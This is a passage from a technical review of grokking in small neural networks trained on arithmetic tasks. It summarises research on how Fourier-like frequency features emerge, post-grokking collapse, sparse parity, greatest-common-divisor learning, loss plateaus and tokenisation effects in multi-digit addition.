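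Tian and colleagues also varied the amount of data on a harder task, raising one number to the power of another modulo 1997. They tried many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. As they allowed larger numbers as inputs, fewer combinations led to memorisation, and with some, the network learned the training and test examples at the same time. They interpret this as the two regions becoming more aligned, but they couldn't measure the regions directly.

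A more basic problem is that partial overlap almost restates grokking. Any network that fits its training sums but fails on the test sums is, by definition, in the training region and outside the test region. The overlap doesn't explain what then moves the network into the test region. To explain that, Tian and colleagues rely on the training loss, which kept falling from about 0.002 to 0.0002 in their grokking run after training accuracy had reached 100%.

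### Collapse after grokking

A network that has generalised can later stop generalising, even when its training data stay the same. Prakash and Martin call a late loss of generalisation "anti-grokking". Tian and colleagues use the same word for networks that never generalise. Temporary losses are common in some set-ups. Hampton and colleagues trained 25 ordinary two-layer transformers for 50,000 epochs, and all of them passed 95% test accuracy. Of these, 22 were at 95% or below at one or more later checks, but 23 of the 25 were above 95% at the end of training.

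In *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers*, Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi (2026) looked for the cause of much larger drops in accuracy. They trained transformers on addition modulo 113, using the optimiser Muon for the hidden weights and the more common AdamW for the embedding and output weights. Muon keeps the size of its updates nearly constant even when the gradients become tiny. All nine Muon settings they tried led to grokking, and all nine networks later lost accuracy, as did four of the seven networks that grokked with AdamW alone.

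To locate the fault, the team saved five networks immediately before and after the update that made them fail, then swapped the output layers, or readouts, between the two versions of each network. The pre-update readout still worked on the post-update activations, with test accuracy between 91% and 100%, but the post-update readout did badly even on the pre-update activations. The team also fitted a separate linear readout to the activations at some failed checkpoints, using only training sums. It got 98.2–100% of the unseen sums right, so the activations still contained the answers. The same procedure had scored at most about 1% while the networks were memorising, so these networks hadn't gone back to their earlier solution. Their training accuracy also fell, unlike in ungrokking.

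The damage came from a small change in the readout acting on a very large average activation. If h is the activation vector for one sum, μ is the average over the training sums and ΔW is the change in the readout, the logits change by

ΔW h = ΔW μ + ΔW (h − μ).

The first term is the same for every input, so it raises or lowers each answer's score regardless of the question. By the time of the failures, the length of μ had grown to more than 10,000. In one network, adding only the first term reduced test accuracy from 100% to 0.93%, the same drop the full update caused. Adding only the second term left accuracy at 100%.

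Janati and colleagues connect this growth to rounding errors in the loss calculation. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits should add up to zero, but they may not in 32-bit arithmetic when the loss is tiny. Switching to a more accurate calculation at step 6,000 prevented all five networks from failing on training and test sums at the same time, up to step 100,000. Reducing Muon's learning rate tenfold prevented none of these failures. Correcting the gradient only at the failing update didn't help, so the problem must have built up earlier.

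More accurate arithmetic isn't a complete remedy. The team also used the accurate loss from the start to train four networks that rescale their activations to a standard size. All four generalised, then failed between steps 14,271 and 15,789. This time updates to the embeddings caused the damage, and a new readout recovered from 2.65% to 93.82% of the unseen answers.

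## How do the frequencies arise during training?

Theories about weight decay and rounding errors explain why a network moves away from its memorised answers, but not why its new solution consists of waves. He and colleagues give the most detailed account of how the waves arise. For this part of their work, they trained a two-layer network on the complete table of sums. With no test set there is no grokking, which leaves the simpler problem of explaining how random weights turn into clean waves.

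Before training, a hidden unit's input weights are a list of p random values, one for each number in the task. Any such list is a sum of waves of all the available frequencies, plus a constant. With p = 23 there are 11 frequencies, and each wave starts with a random size and offset. By the end of training, one frequency accounts for nearly all of the unit's input weights, and the same frequency accounts for nearly all of its output weights.

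### A race inside each unit

He and colleagues mostly ran their experiments with ReLU units, but their proofs use units that square their input. The substitution is reasonable for this task because accuracy stayed at 100% when they replaced the ReLU in a trained network with a square or an absolute value. Replacing it with x or x³, which change sign when their input does, lowered accuracy to about 4%, the level of random guessing.

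The early stage of training is fairly easy to analyse, because small weights give every answer a probability close to 1/p. The slope of the loss with respect to a logit is the answer's predicted probability, minus 1 if the answer is correct. As long as the probabilities stay near 1/p, this slope does not depend on the weights, so no unit affects how another unit changes. The frequencies within a unit also grow separately, because the product of a wave in a, a wave in b and a wave in a + b averages to zero over the complete table unless all three have the same frequency.

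For one frequency in one unit, let α and β be the sizes of the input and output waves, and φ and ψ their offsets. The misalignment is D = 2φ − ψ. Writing a prime for the rate of change, the equations are approximately

α′ = 2pαβ cos D

β′ = pα² cos D

D′ = −p(4β + α²/β) sin D.

(The paper prints a minus sign inside the last bracket, but its separate equations for φ and ψ imply a plus.) Both waves grow if D is less than 90 degrees and shrink if it is more. Meanwhile, the third equation moves D towards zero, so the output offset approaches twice the input offset. This explains the doubled offsets that Yip and colleagues found in trained networks. Alignment also comes early, because the equations keep α²β sin D constant. By the time both waves have doubled in size, sin D has fallen to an eighth of its starting value.

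### What a 10% head start does

With the offsets aligned, cos D is 1 and the equations reduce to

α′ = 2pαβ and β′ = pα².

They keep α² − 2β² constant, so as the two waves grow, α approaches √2β. Along the line α = √2β there is only one equation left, α′ = √2pα², and its solution is

α(t) = α₀/(1 − √2pα₀t).

If growth were merely proportional to size, a frequency that started 10% ahead of another would stay 10% ahead. Here growth is proportional to the square of the size, so the lead widens:

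| Larger frequency | Smaller frequency | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 11 | 5.5 | 2 |
| 110 | 10 | 11 |
| Diverges | 11 | – |

In the formula, the stronger frequency's magnitude becomes infinite when the weaker one's has grown only 11-fold. This example is calculated from He and colleagues' equations and doesn't appear in their paper. Real weights stay finite because the approximation fails once the logits are large enough to move the probabilities away from 1/p. The units then begin to affect one another. Smaller starting weights allow a larger gap between the two frequencies before that happens.

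He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism, because a unit's random starting weights determine its final frequency. They also describe the frequencies as competing, although in these equations no frequency slows the growth of another.

Their proof covers only the case in which all frequencies start at the same size. The frequency with the smallest misalignment then dominates with high probability, after a time of roughly log p divided by the product of p and the starting size. When sizes differ as well, they rely on simulations, in which large and well-aligned frequencies tend to dominate. By the same equations, on the line α = √2β, a frequency that starts 60 degrees out of alignment takes about 8% longer to diverge than an aligned one of equal size, and one that starts 120 degrees out takes about 46% longer. So a 10% advantage in size makes up for 60 degrees of misalignment but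 not for 120.

ReLU units follow this pattern less cleanly. When He et al. started some of them with a single frequency, small waves appeared at multiples of that frequency, such as three and five times it in the input weights. Squaring makes training unstable in practice, because the few units that happen to start well aligned grow much faster than the rest and dominate the output.

### Majority voting

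A unit with one frequency gives a poor answer by itself. If it squares its input and its offsets are aligned, its contribution to the logit of c is proportional to

cos²(w(a − b)/2) · [cos(w(a + b − c)) + 2cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)].

Only the first term in the square brackets peaks at the right answer. The other two depend on the unit's own offset φ, so they peak at different wrong answers in different units. Three equally strong units with offsets of 0, 120 and 240 degrees are enough to cancel these two terms, while their first terms add up. He et al. call this majority voting. In their wide networks, the offsets for each frequency are spread almost evenly round the circle, so the other two terms cancel well.

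The factor in front, which depends on a − b, doesn't cancel. It is the square of the Pizza's factor, and it leaves a trace even when the network has the same number of equally strong units for every frequency. Adding up all the frequencies then gives answer c a logit proportional to

−1 + (p/2)[c = a + b] + (p/4)[c = 2a] + (p/4)[c = 2b],

where each square bracket is 1 if the equation inside it holds modulo p and 0 otherwise. There are spurious peaks at 2a and 2b, each half as high above the background as the right answer. For 3 + 8 with p = 23, the right answer, 11, scores 10.5, while 6 and 16 score 4.75 and all other answers score −1. The network still answers correctly, and larger weights widen the gap until the right answer has nearly all the probability.

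He et al. tested how much variety the vote needs by building networks with 128 units of fixed strength at p = 23. The average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.03 with four, and about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ with all 11. Variety in the offsets mattered even more. When they kept all 11 frequencies but confined the offsets to a fifth of the circle, the loss was 4.82, worse than the 3.14 of random guessing.

### Why some networks keep only a few frequencies

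If each unit settled on its frequency independently, a wide network should end up with every possible frequency. The 512-unit network of He and colleagues kept all 11 frequencies, but the transformer of Nanda and colleagues relied on only five of 56. One likely reason is that all the transformer's hidden units share a learned embedding.

Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, studied this kind of selection in networks with a learned embedding, two hidden layers and strong weight decay. Every frequency is present in the random starting embedding, but usually only three to five survive as circles. For each of ten starting embeddings, they ran training 50 times, varying the other starting weights and the training split. A frequency's initial strength correlated with its survival rate at 0.85. When they changed one frequency's initial strength by hand, it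 nearly always survived if it started much stronger than the others and rarely did if it started much weaker. Early growth also helped to predict survival, and a simple classifier that used both initial strength and early growth was right 83.8% of the time.

Weight decay seems to remove the weaker circles. Ding and colleagues found that without it, all frequencies survived and the network failed to generalise. The number that survived fell as they increased the decay, and was higher when the embedding vectors were longer.

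Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, give a theoretical reason for this selection, though for networks without a shared embedding. In their equations, weight decay sets a threshold: a frequency has to start large enough, and well enough aligned, to outgrow the decay, or it shrinks to nothing. They trained networks on 80% of the table with a tenth of the training answers replaced by random ones. The result depended strongly on the decay:

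| Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Fits all training answers, including the random ones, but gets no test sums right |
| 0.0001 | Fits nearly all training answers and gets nearly all test sums right |
| 0.0005 | Gets the test sums right and stops fitting the random answers |
| 0.001 | Fails to converge |

Most units shrank towards zero during training. The few that grew each had a strongly dominant frequency, and the correctly labelled sums drove nearly all of their growth.

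In the same paper, Wang and colleagues also derive the waves from the data. This fills a gap in the account of He and colleagues, who split the weights into waves because earlier research had found waves in trained networks. If the first number is always 3, the answer is b + 3 for every b, so this part of the table shifts the list of numbers by three places. Shifting a wave changes its offset but not its frequency, and waves are the basic patterns that every shift preserves in this way. Early in training, the main part of the gradient depends on the data only through such shifts, so it can't mix frequencies. This holds exactly only for the complete table. For a random part of the table, Wang and colleagues show that the errors average to zero and become smaller as p grows.

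### Together or one at a time

The equations so far don't require the frequencies to arise one at a time. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) argue in *Alternating Gradient Flows* that they do if the starting weights are small enough. Their theory divides hidden units into dormant ones, whose weights are too close to zero to affect the output, and active ones. Training then alternates between two steps.

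In the first step, each dormant unit turns towards the pattern that best matches the network's remaining error. This match is called utility, and it is the dot product of the unit's output and the error, averaged over the data. The loss hardly changes during this step, because dormant units contribute almost nothing to the output. Eventually one unit grows large enough to affect the output noticeably. In the second step, the active units quickly adjust to one another and the loss drops. The remaining error then determines which pattern the dormant units turn towards next. The loss curve therefore looks like a staircase, with a loss plateau before each drop.

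For modular addition, each drop corresponds to a new frequency, and the order depends on how the network receives its numbers. Kunin and colleagues represent the number a by a fixed list of p values, shifted round by a places. The network learns the strongest frequency in this list first. If S₁, S₂ and so on are the strengths in decreasing order, the loss after k frequencies is

(S²ₖ₊₁ + S²ₖ₊₂ + ...)/p.

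In the example, p is 20 and the list contains three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The formula gives a loss of 6.56 at the start, then 1.56, 0.31 and zero as the network learns each wave. The predicted minimum wait for a frequency, counted from the start of training, is proportional to 1/S³, so halving the strength S makes the wait eight times as long. A network with 18 hidden units learned the three waves from strongest to weakest, close to the predicted times.

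However, most studies of modular addition use one-hot inputs, where the list for the number a has a 1 in place a and zeros elsewhere. Such a list contains every frequency at the same strength, so the theory doesn't predict any order of learning. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to longer sequences and to any finite group. Its proof that the network learns the parts of the task one at a time requires those parts to differ in importance. Almost every encoding meets this condition, but one-hot inputs for modular addition don't. With one-hot inputs for groups such as the rearrangements of five objects, the network does learn smaller representations first. This preference is weak with two inputs and grows with the length of the sequence. In modular addition with an odd modulus, all the frequencies have representations of the same size, so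 the theory still doesn't predict an order.

With one-hot inputs and extremely small starting weights, the loss could still fall in steps, but the random start would determine the order. With ordinary starting weights, hundreds of units are likely to reach their fast-growth stage at overlapping times, so the steps would blur together. Kunin and colleagues acknowledge that loss curves often aren't visibly stepwise. They suggest that a smooth curve may consist of many small transitions, which would explain how single units can change suddenly while the whole network changes gradually.

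### Independent first, then interacting

Yuandong Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, describes an intermediate account in which units first learn separately and then fill in what is missing. His theory divides training into three stages and, unlike the staircase theory, covers training on part of the table.

In the first stage, lazy learning, the output layer fits the training answers while the hidden layer barely changes. This is similar to the lazy training of Kumar and colleagues. If the fit is perfect, no error remains to train the hidden layer. Weight decay prevents a perfect fit by keeping the output weights slightly too small, and the leftover error carries information about the right answers back to the hidden layer. In experiments with addition modulo 71, networks trained on 40% of the addition table grokked with a weight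 decay of 0.0002 but not without it. Useful information can also reach the hidden layer before the output layer has finished fitting, which is how Tian explains grokking without weight decay. He tested this by starting the output weights at zero, so that random values wouldn't obscure the early signal, and the networks learned their features faster.

In the second stage, independent feature learning, each unit's weights w change so as to increase an energy function:

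E(w) = ½|Yᵀσ(Xw)|².

Here X contains the training inputs, Y contains the correct answers (centred to have a mean of zero) and σ is the activation function. The energy E is high when the unit's total activation differs strongly from answer to answer. For units that square their input, with the complete table and an odd modulus M, Tian proves that every local maximum of E is a single frequency and that all the maxima have the same height, M/16. The frequencies are therefore tied, as in the staircase theory. Each unit's starting weights determine which frequency it climbs to, and many frequencies can form in parallel.

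Units begin to affect one another in the third stage, interactive feature learning. If two units have similar activations, the gradient tends to push them apart. If the hidden layer has learned only some frequencies, the energy function changes so that its only maxima are at the missing ones. Learned frequencies are also removed from the utility in the staircase theory, but this happens after every step. In Tian's theory, the change mainly helps complete a set of frequencies that has already formed in parallel.

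Tian also calculates how much data the second stage needs. About M log M random sums are enough to preserve the single-frequency maxima, so the required share of the table falls as M grows. His experiments closely match this prediction. Near the limit, the result also depends on the learning rate. With M = 127 and 20% of the table, networks with learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 learned waves, while a network with a rate of 0.005 reached a memorising solution with much higher energy. When data are scarce, the generalising solution isn't the energy's highest maximum, and a small learning rate helps by keeping the network in the region where gradient ascent leads to that solution.

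### Grids and circles as forces

*Clustering and Alignment* (2024) offered an earlier explanation that doesn't use frequencies. It treats the embeddings of 17 numbers as particles in a plane and looks at the sums of pairs. Clustering pulls two sums together if they have the same answer and otherwise pushes them apart, more strongly the closer they are. Alignment comes from weight decay, which keeps the hidden layer's weights and constant terms small. Training can then adjust mainly the direction of each unit's weights, so the units line up with particular sums, and the sums settle into the Pizza's pattern.

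A simulation with only these forces produced the same structures as the trained networks. Strengthening the alignment force from 0.5 to 1 and then 2 raised the number of runs that formed circles from 0 to 17 and then 56 out of 100, and the rest formed grids. In real networks, stronger weight decay raised the number from 0 to 18 out of 100. The agreement is suggestive, but the formulas for the forces come from informal arguments, not from the network's gradients. A plane also has room for only one circle, so the model can't explain how a network ends up with several frequencies. Even the networks with circles averaged only 60–77% accuracy on held-out sums, perhaps because a network with a single circle does badly on pairs of numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle.

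### What each account assumes

| Account | Starting weights | Activation | Loss | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Small | Square in most proofs, ReLU in most experiments | Cross-entropy | Complete table |
| Kunin and colleagues | Close to zero | Square | Squared error | Complete table |
| Tian | Random hidden weights of ordinary size | Square in the main proofs | Squared error | A random part of the table is enough |
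| Wang and colleagues | Small | Smooth near zero | Cross-entropy | 80% of the table, some answers random |
| *Clustering and Alignment* | Random | ReLU | Cross-entropy | 80% of the distinct pairs |

The choice of loss probably matters least at the start of training, because when the outputs are close to uniform, both squared error and cross-entropy (the loss based on the logarithm of the right answer's probability) reward a unit for matching the right answers. It matters more later, when cross-entropy keeps rewarding larger logits and squared error doesn't.

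The starting weights and the encoding matter more for whether frequencies arrive one at a time. Frequencies arrive in distinct steps only if some units stay dormant while others finish learning, and the order is predictable only if the frequencies differ in strength. A learned embedding could make their strengths unequal by chance, since its random starting values favour some frequencies over others. That would fit Ding and colleagues' finding that initially strong frequencies tend to survive, but they did not measure the order in which the network began to use them. None of the proofs covers a transformer with learned attention, so applying these mechanisms to the network with p = 113 is still an extrapolation from simpler models.

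## Do other arithmetic tasks show the same jumps?

Networks often improve suddenly on other arithmetic tasks too, but only some of these jumps mark a switch from one working algorithm to another. In modular multiplication, the network switches from memorised products to a rule, much as it does in addition. On other tasks, it either has no earlier solution to replace or adds a new piece to a procedure it already uses. The jump can also disappear when researchers change the network, the training data or the way numbers are written.

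| Task | What the network learns | Does accuracy jump? | Does the algorithm change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular multiplication | To add exponents on circles | Yes | Yes, from memorised products to a rule |
| Sparse parity, fresh examples | Which few inputs matter | Usually | No, there is no earlier solution |
| Sparse parity, small training set | Which few inputs matter | Yes | Yes, a few units take over from many |
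| Greatest common divisor | A list of divisors to check | Yes, in several steps | Probably not, the list gets longer |
| Sums of neighbouring numbers | Which inputs each answer needs | Yes | A full solution replaces a partial one |
| Nine-digit addition | Sums of three-digit chunks | No | No sign of it |
| Three-digit addition | Depends on the run | In some runs | From memorised sums to a rule, if the run generalises |

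### Modular multiplication

Listing the nonzero numbers as powers of a single number turns multiplication into addition, as in the earlier example modulo 7. A table for p = 11 also shows what happens when the exponents run past the end:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 2, modulo 11 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 6 |

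To multiply 7 by 8, we look up their exponents, 7 and 3, and add them to get 10. The exponents start again after 9, so 10 counts as 0, and the answer is 2⁰ = 1. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, since 56 is five elevens plus one. Mathematicians call the exponent the discrete logarithm. Zero isn't a power of 2, so it isn't in the table.

Nguyen applied this relabelling to a transformer trained on multiplication modulo 113, with zero left out. The powers of 3 run through all 112 remaining numbers, so products modulo 113 become sums of exponents modulo 112. The training settings matched those of Nanda and colleagues' addition run, and the timing was similar. The transformer memorised its training products by about epoch 500, and its test loss dropped between epochs 9,000 and 14,000.

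Four frequencies (2, 8, 47 and 56) stand out in the embedding when the numbers are ordered by their exponents, but none do in the usual order. Reordering also raises the number of hidden units with more than 85% of their variation at a single frequency from none to 496 of 512. Nguyen found the same kind of pattern for ten primes between 59 and 113, and in about 80% of the seeds tried at p = 113.

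Of these four frequencies, only 47 separates a number from its negative, for example 5 from 108. The exponents of such a pair differ by 56, and the circles for 2, 8 and 56 put them at the same point. Deleting frequency 47 should therefore make the network confuse every product with its negative and cut its accuracy to about half. Nguyen doesn't discuss this effect.

A deletion test like this would be useful because Nguyen's evidence consists of patterns in the weights and activations. That evidence also doesn't establish that the network runs a Clock, despite the name "Discrete-Log Clock", since a Pizza's hidden units respond to single frequencies too.

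*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that transformers had a 31% shorter delay before generalising on multiplication than on addition. But among five seeds on multiplication, the longest delay was more than three times the shortest, so the difference could be due to chance.

### Sparse parity

In the sparse parity task, the input is a row of n values, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of k of them. The network has to learn which k positions matter. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions. A guess with two of the three positions right agrees with the correct answer half the time, the same as a guess with none right. Because a partly correct guess doesn't improve accuracy, the task is a good test of whether a network can make progress while its accuracy stays at chance.

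Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network on this task, mostly with fresh examples at every step. In nearly all of them the error stayed flat for a long time and then fell quickly. In a million runs, none finished far sooner than the typical one. This is evidence against the idea that training is a more or less random search for the right positions, since a random search should sometimes succeed early. The finishing time also depended mostly on the starting weights and very little on which examples the network saw.

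Barak and colleagues explain the steady progress by a small bias in the gradient. Take a single ReLU unit whose weights all start at 1, and let the loss be −y times the unit's output, where y is the correct answer. The average slope of the loss for weight i is

−E[y · xᵢ · 1(x₁ + ... + xₙ > 0)],

where E is the average over all inputs and the last factor is 1 if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. If position i matters, xᵢ also appears in y, and the two copies cancel because xᵢ² = 1. This leaves a product of k − 1 inputs. If position i doesn't matter, there is nothing to cancel, and the product has k + 1 inputs. The sign of the whole sum is more strongly related to the shorter products.

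For n = 5 and k = 2, the formula gives a slope of −3/16 for the two weights that matter and +1/16 for the other three. Gradient descent therefore raises the relevant weights and lowers the others from the first step. The difference between the slopes shrinks as n grows, so for a long row the gradient from any one batch is mostly noise, and the signal has to build up over many batches.

A simplified network shows why accuracy doesn't reflect this build-up. It divides the inputs into k blocks, each with one position that matters, computes a weighted sum for each block, and multiplies the sums. If all weights start at the same value, the weight w on each position that matters grows at the rate

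w′ = wᵏ⁻¹,

while the average gradient for all other weights is zero. For k = 3, growth is proportional to w², the same law that lets one frequency outrun the others in modular addition. Suppose each block has 100 inputs and all weights start at 1. The 99 irrelevant inputs in a block typically add up to about 10 in size, so w has to reach about 10 before it stands out. That takes 90% of the time that w needs to grow without limit. Barak and colleagues prove that, for k of 3 or more, the share of training spent with an error of at least 49% approaches 100% as the blocks get longer.

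They also found that the largest change in any weight since the start of training reveals the progress in ordinary networks. This quantity increased during the plateau and behaved differently when the network trained on random answers.

The plateau depends on the network as well as the task. In two wide networks whose hidden units raised their input to the kth power, the error fell steadily from the start of training.

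A network trained on fresh examples has nothing to memorise, so its jump doesn't replace an earlier solution. Barak and colleagues got grokking on the same task by using a small, fixed training set and weight decay. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, examined what happens inside a network trained this way. Their network had 1,000 hidden units and was trained on 1,000 examples, each with 40 inputs, of which three mattered.

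To find which hidden units determined the network's predictions at a given point in training, they deleted the units with the smallest weights, one by one, for as long as the predictions stayed the same. The number of units left dropped by orders of magnitude as test accuracy jumped. In five runs, the final networks needed only 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 units. Until shortly before the jump, these units had about the same average weight norm as the rest. Their weights then grew rapidly while those of the other units slowly shrank.

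This shows one circuit displacing another more clearly than most of the evidence from modular addition does, because the two sets of units hardly overlap. It also qualifies the idea that grokking happens because weights shrink, since the new circuit took over by growing, although weight decay did remove the old one.

What the small circuit computes is less certain. Three inputs have eight possible combinations, and a network can use one hidden unit for each. Merrill and colleagues also constructed a version with six units, so both observed sizes, six and eight, match a known solution. They suggest only as a guess that the trained networks use these solutions, because they compared the number of units and not what each one does. Four units would be enough, but none of their networks learned that solution.

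The large, early circuit doesn't purely memorise either. When the team trained transformers on modular addition, accuracy on unseen sums before grokking was about what a network would get by answering a + b with the memorised answer to b + a. On modular division, where order matters, accuracy was near zero.

### Greatest common divisor

A network can also improve in many separate jumps without changing its procedure. Charton (2023), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, trained four-layer transformers to find the largest number that divides two numbers, each up to a million. Each transformer received the numbers as digits in some base B and saw fresh examples throughout training.

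Charton found that nearly all of the network's answers came from a short list of divisors. The network answers with the largest number on the list that divides both inputs. In base 10, the list consists of the products of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 with 1, 5 or 25. The network therefore answers 5 for every pair whose greatest common divisor is 15, and 1 for every pair whose greatest common divisor is 7. Only 13 of the numbers from 1 to 100 are on the list, but the network gets 84.7% of random pairs right because small greatest common divisors are by far the most common.

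The list begins with numbers that are easy to check from the last digits. In base 10, a number is divisible by 5 if it ends in 0 or 5. As training continues, the list gets longer in steps. This is what happened in base 30:

| Epoch | New prime power | New correct answers up to 100 | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2, 4, 3, 9 and 5 | These, 1 and their products | 17 |
| About 50 | 25 | 25, 50, 75 and 100 | 21 |
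| About 220 | 8 | 8, 24, 40 and 72 | 25 |
| About 660 | 27 | 27 and 54 | 27 |

The network learns correct answers in batches because each new prime power combines with those it has already learned. Once it can check divisibility by 8, it can also recognise 24, because it could already check divisibility by 3.

In base 1000, the network predicted 13 divisors correctly by epoch 84, and then its training loss stayed flat for about 100 epochs. At epoch 188 it got 0.2% of the pairs with a greatest common divisor of 3 right, and by epoch 193 it got 93% right. Because 3 doesn't divide 1000, a number's last digits don't show whether it is divisible by 3, so the network needs a different check. By epoch 220 it predicted 22 divisors correctly.

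Charton calls this "grokking" but points out that, unlike grokking in the original sense, it has no memorising stage because the examples are fresh. The two share only the long stagnation and the sudden improvement.

The training data strongly affect when the steps occur. A random pair of integers has greatest common divisor k with probability 6/(π²k²), so 27 comes up about once in 1,200 pairs. When Charton replaced 5% of the examples with pairs whose divisors were evenly spread, the last step in base 30 came at epoch 175 instead of epoch 660. The data also affect how sharp the steps are. When the training set had many more small numbers, each step took several epochs, during which the network gave the old answer for some pairs and the new one for others.

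One experiment shows especially clearly that accuracy can jump without a change in the procedure. When all greatest common divisors from 1 to 100 were equally common in training, a base-10 network got 81% of random pairs right at epoch 266, 6% at epoch 267 and 4% at epoch 268. It still sorted the pairs into essentially the same groups, and only the answer it gave for each group changed. About 61% of random pairs have a greatest common divisor of 1, so accuracy rises or falls by about 61 points whenever the answer for that group changes to or from 1.

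Charton describes the procedure as a sieve, in which each new prime splits the existing groups into multiples and non-multiples. This differs from Euclid's algorithm, the standard method, which repeatedly replaces the larger number with a remainder. On this account, each step extends the same algorithm rather than replacing it with another. But Charton inferred the sieve from the network's answers, not its weights. The check for 3 in base 1000 may well use a different circuit from the check for 5. If so, a study of the weights might find a new phase where the answers show only one more prime added to the sieve.

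### What happens during a plateau

*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) studies what small transformers do before a jump. The main task has 16 input numbers and 16 outputs. The first output is a copy of the first input, and each later output is the sum, modulo 17, of the input at the same position and the one before it. The models were trained on fresh examples without weight decay, so the plateau doesn't come from memorising or shrinking weights.

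The transformer soon learned to copy the first number but got most of the others wrong. Within about 50 steps, around 80% of its outputs were identical to the next output. The internal vectors at different output positions also became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95. Neither pattern was present at the start of training, so gradient descent created both.

Attention began to improve while the loss was still almost flat. Each output requires only one or two of the inputs, and Gopalani and Hu measured the share of total attention that went to those inputs. This share rose gradually from near 0 to about 0.8.

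They then tested whether attention was the bottleneck. Multiplying the attention to the right inputs by 10 from the start made the network learn faster and kept the similarity of its vectors below about 0.6. Multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 prolonged the plateau. The plateau disappeared when they gave a new network the attention weights and embeddings of a fully trained one and trained only the remaining parts, but it remained when they supplied the trained hidden layer or embeddings without the attention.

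These interventions are good evidence that slow learning of attention prolongs the plateau on this task. Gopalani and Hu leave open why attention is slow to learn. Attention also can't explain every plateau, because many of the parity networks don't have it.

The same general pattern appeared in other tasks, though the partial solution differed:

| Task | What the network can do during the plateau |
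|---|---|
| Running totals, modulo 17 | Copy the first number |
| Rearranging a sequence as instructed | Output the right items in the wrong order |
| Adding numbers of up to four digits | Predict the leading digit of the sum, 0 or 1 |
| Counting how often each item occurs | Repeat one answer |

Copying or reversing a sequence produced only a very short plateau. When the correct output was the first input repeated 16 times, the loss had no noticeable plateau. Gopalani and Hu suggest that the early repetition occurs because repetitive sequences are easy for a transformer to learn.

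They also found nearly parallel vectors early in the training of two families of language models, Pythia and OLMo-2. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, the average similarity was about 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600. This shows that the early state also occurs in large models, but not that large models later learn arithmetic in a jump.

### Addition with several digits

A tokeniser splits a language model's input into pieces called tokens, which often contain several digits of a number. The tokeniser of Meta's Llama 3 models gives every number from 0 to 999 its own token and splits longer numbers into chunks of up to three digits. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Convergent Evolution* that this splitting affects what a network learns about addition.

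They trained transformers with about 300 million parameters from scratch on sums, using that tokeniser. With numbers of up to nine digits, training and test accuracy both rose smoothly to nearly 100% for two seeds and two optimisers, AdamW and Muon. With numbers of up to three digits, the outcome depended on the run. Under AdamW, one seed reached 100% on the training sums, and its test accuracy jumped later, after about 1.5 to 2 billion tokens. The other seed never fully learned the training sums, and its test accuracy stayed at chance.

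Fu and colleagues explain the difference by the arithmetic that each token requires. Take 412,700,650 + 135,450,500. The last chunks add up to 1,150, so the network has to output 150 and carry 1. The middle chunks and the carry add up to 1,151, which gives 151 and another carry. The first chunks then give 548. In general, each chunk of the answer is

cᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ + carry) mod 1000,

so long addition contains modular addition. This favours circles whose periods divide 1000. The trained networks did have strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and a simple classifier could read a number's remainder modulo 2, 5 or 10 from its embedding almost perfectly.

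In the three-digit task, the sum never exceeded 999, so no sum wrapped round. The training examples would have been the same for addition modulo 1000 or modulo 1111. Fu and colleagues argue that the data therefore don't favour any particular modulus. The waves in these networks varied with the seed and the optimiser, and the classifier stayed near chance.

However, the number of tokens isn't the only difference between the two tasks. There are only about 500,000 three-digit problems, and the networks went through them roughly 1,000 times, so they could have memorised the answers. There are far too many nine-digit problems to memorise. Another experiment by Fu and colleagues partly removes this difference. They trained networks on six-digit addition with two tokenisers, one that splits numbers into three-digit chunks and one that keeps most of them whole. Only the networks using the first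 tokeniser developed the waves and the readable remainders. But the second tokeniser needs up to a million different number tokens, and each appears much less often, which could also make learning harder.

There is therefore fairly good evidence that tokenisation shapes the internal representation, but tokenisation doesn't explain whether learning is sudden. In Gopalani and Hu's four-digit task, every digit was a separate token, so the task also contained modular addition, modulo 10. Their network still learned abruptly, even with fresh examples. It was much smaller, and it wrote the digits of the answer in reverse order. Its plateau may also have been short enough to go unnoticed on a curve that covers 3 billion tokens.

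Fu and colleagues also changed the number base. Networks trained on six-digit addition in base 15 learned remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15. Those trained in base 16 learned no readable remainders, and their waves had seemingly arbitrary frequencies. The proposed reason is that 10 and 15 are each a product of two different primes, so the task splits into two smaller ones, as in the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Because 16 is a power of 2, it doesn't split this way. This can't be the whole explanation, because a prime such as 113 doesn't split either, and networks readily learn circles for it.

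A network trained on worked solutions can learn the steps of a procedure before it gets the answers right. In *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026) trained an 86-million-parameter model on Indonesian explanations of the four basic operations, with numbers of up to three digits. Accuracy on new problems was below 10% early on, rose to about 60% in a middle phase, and eventually passed 80%.

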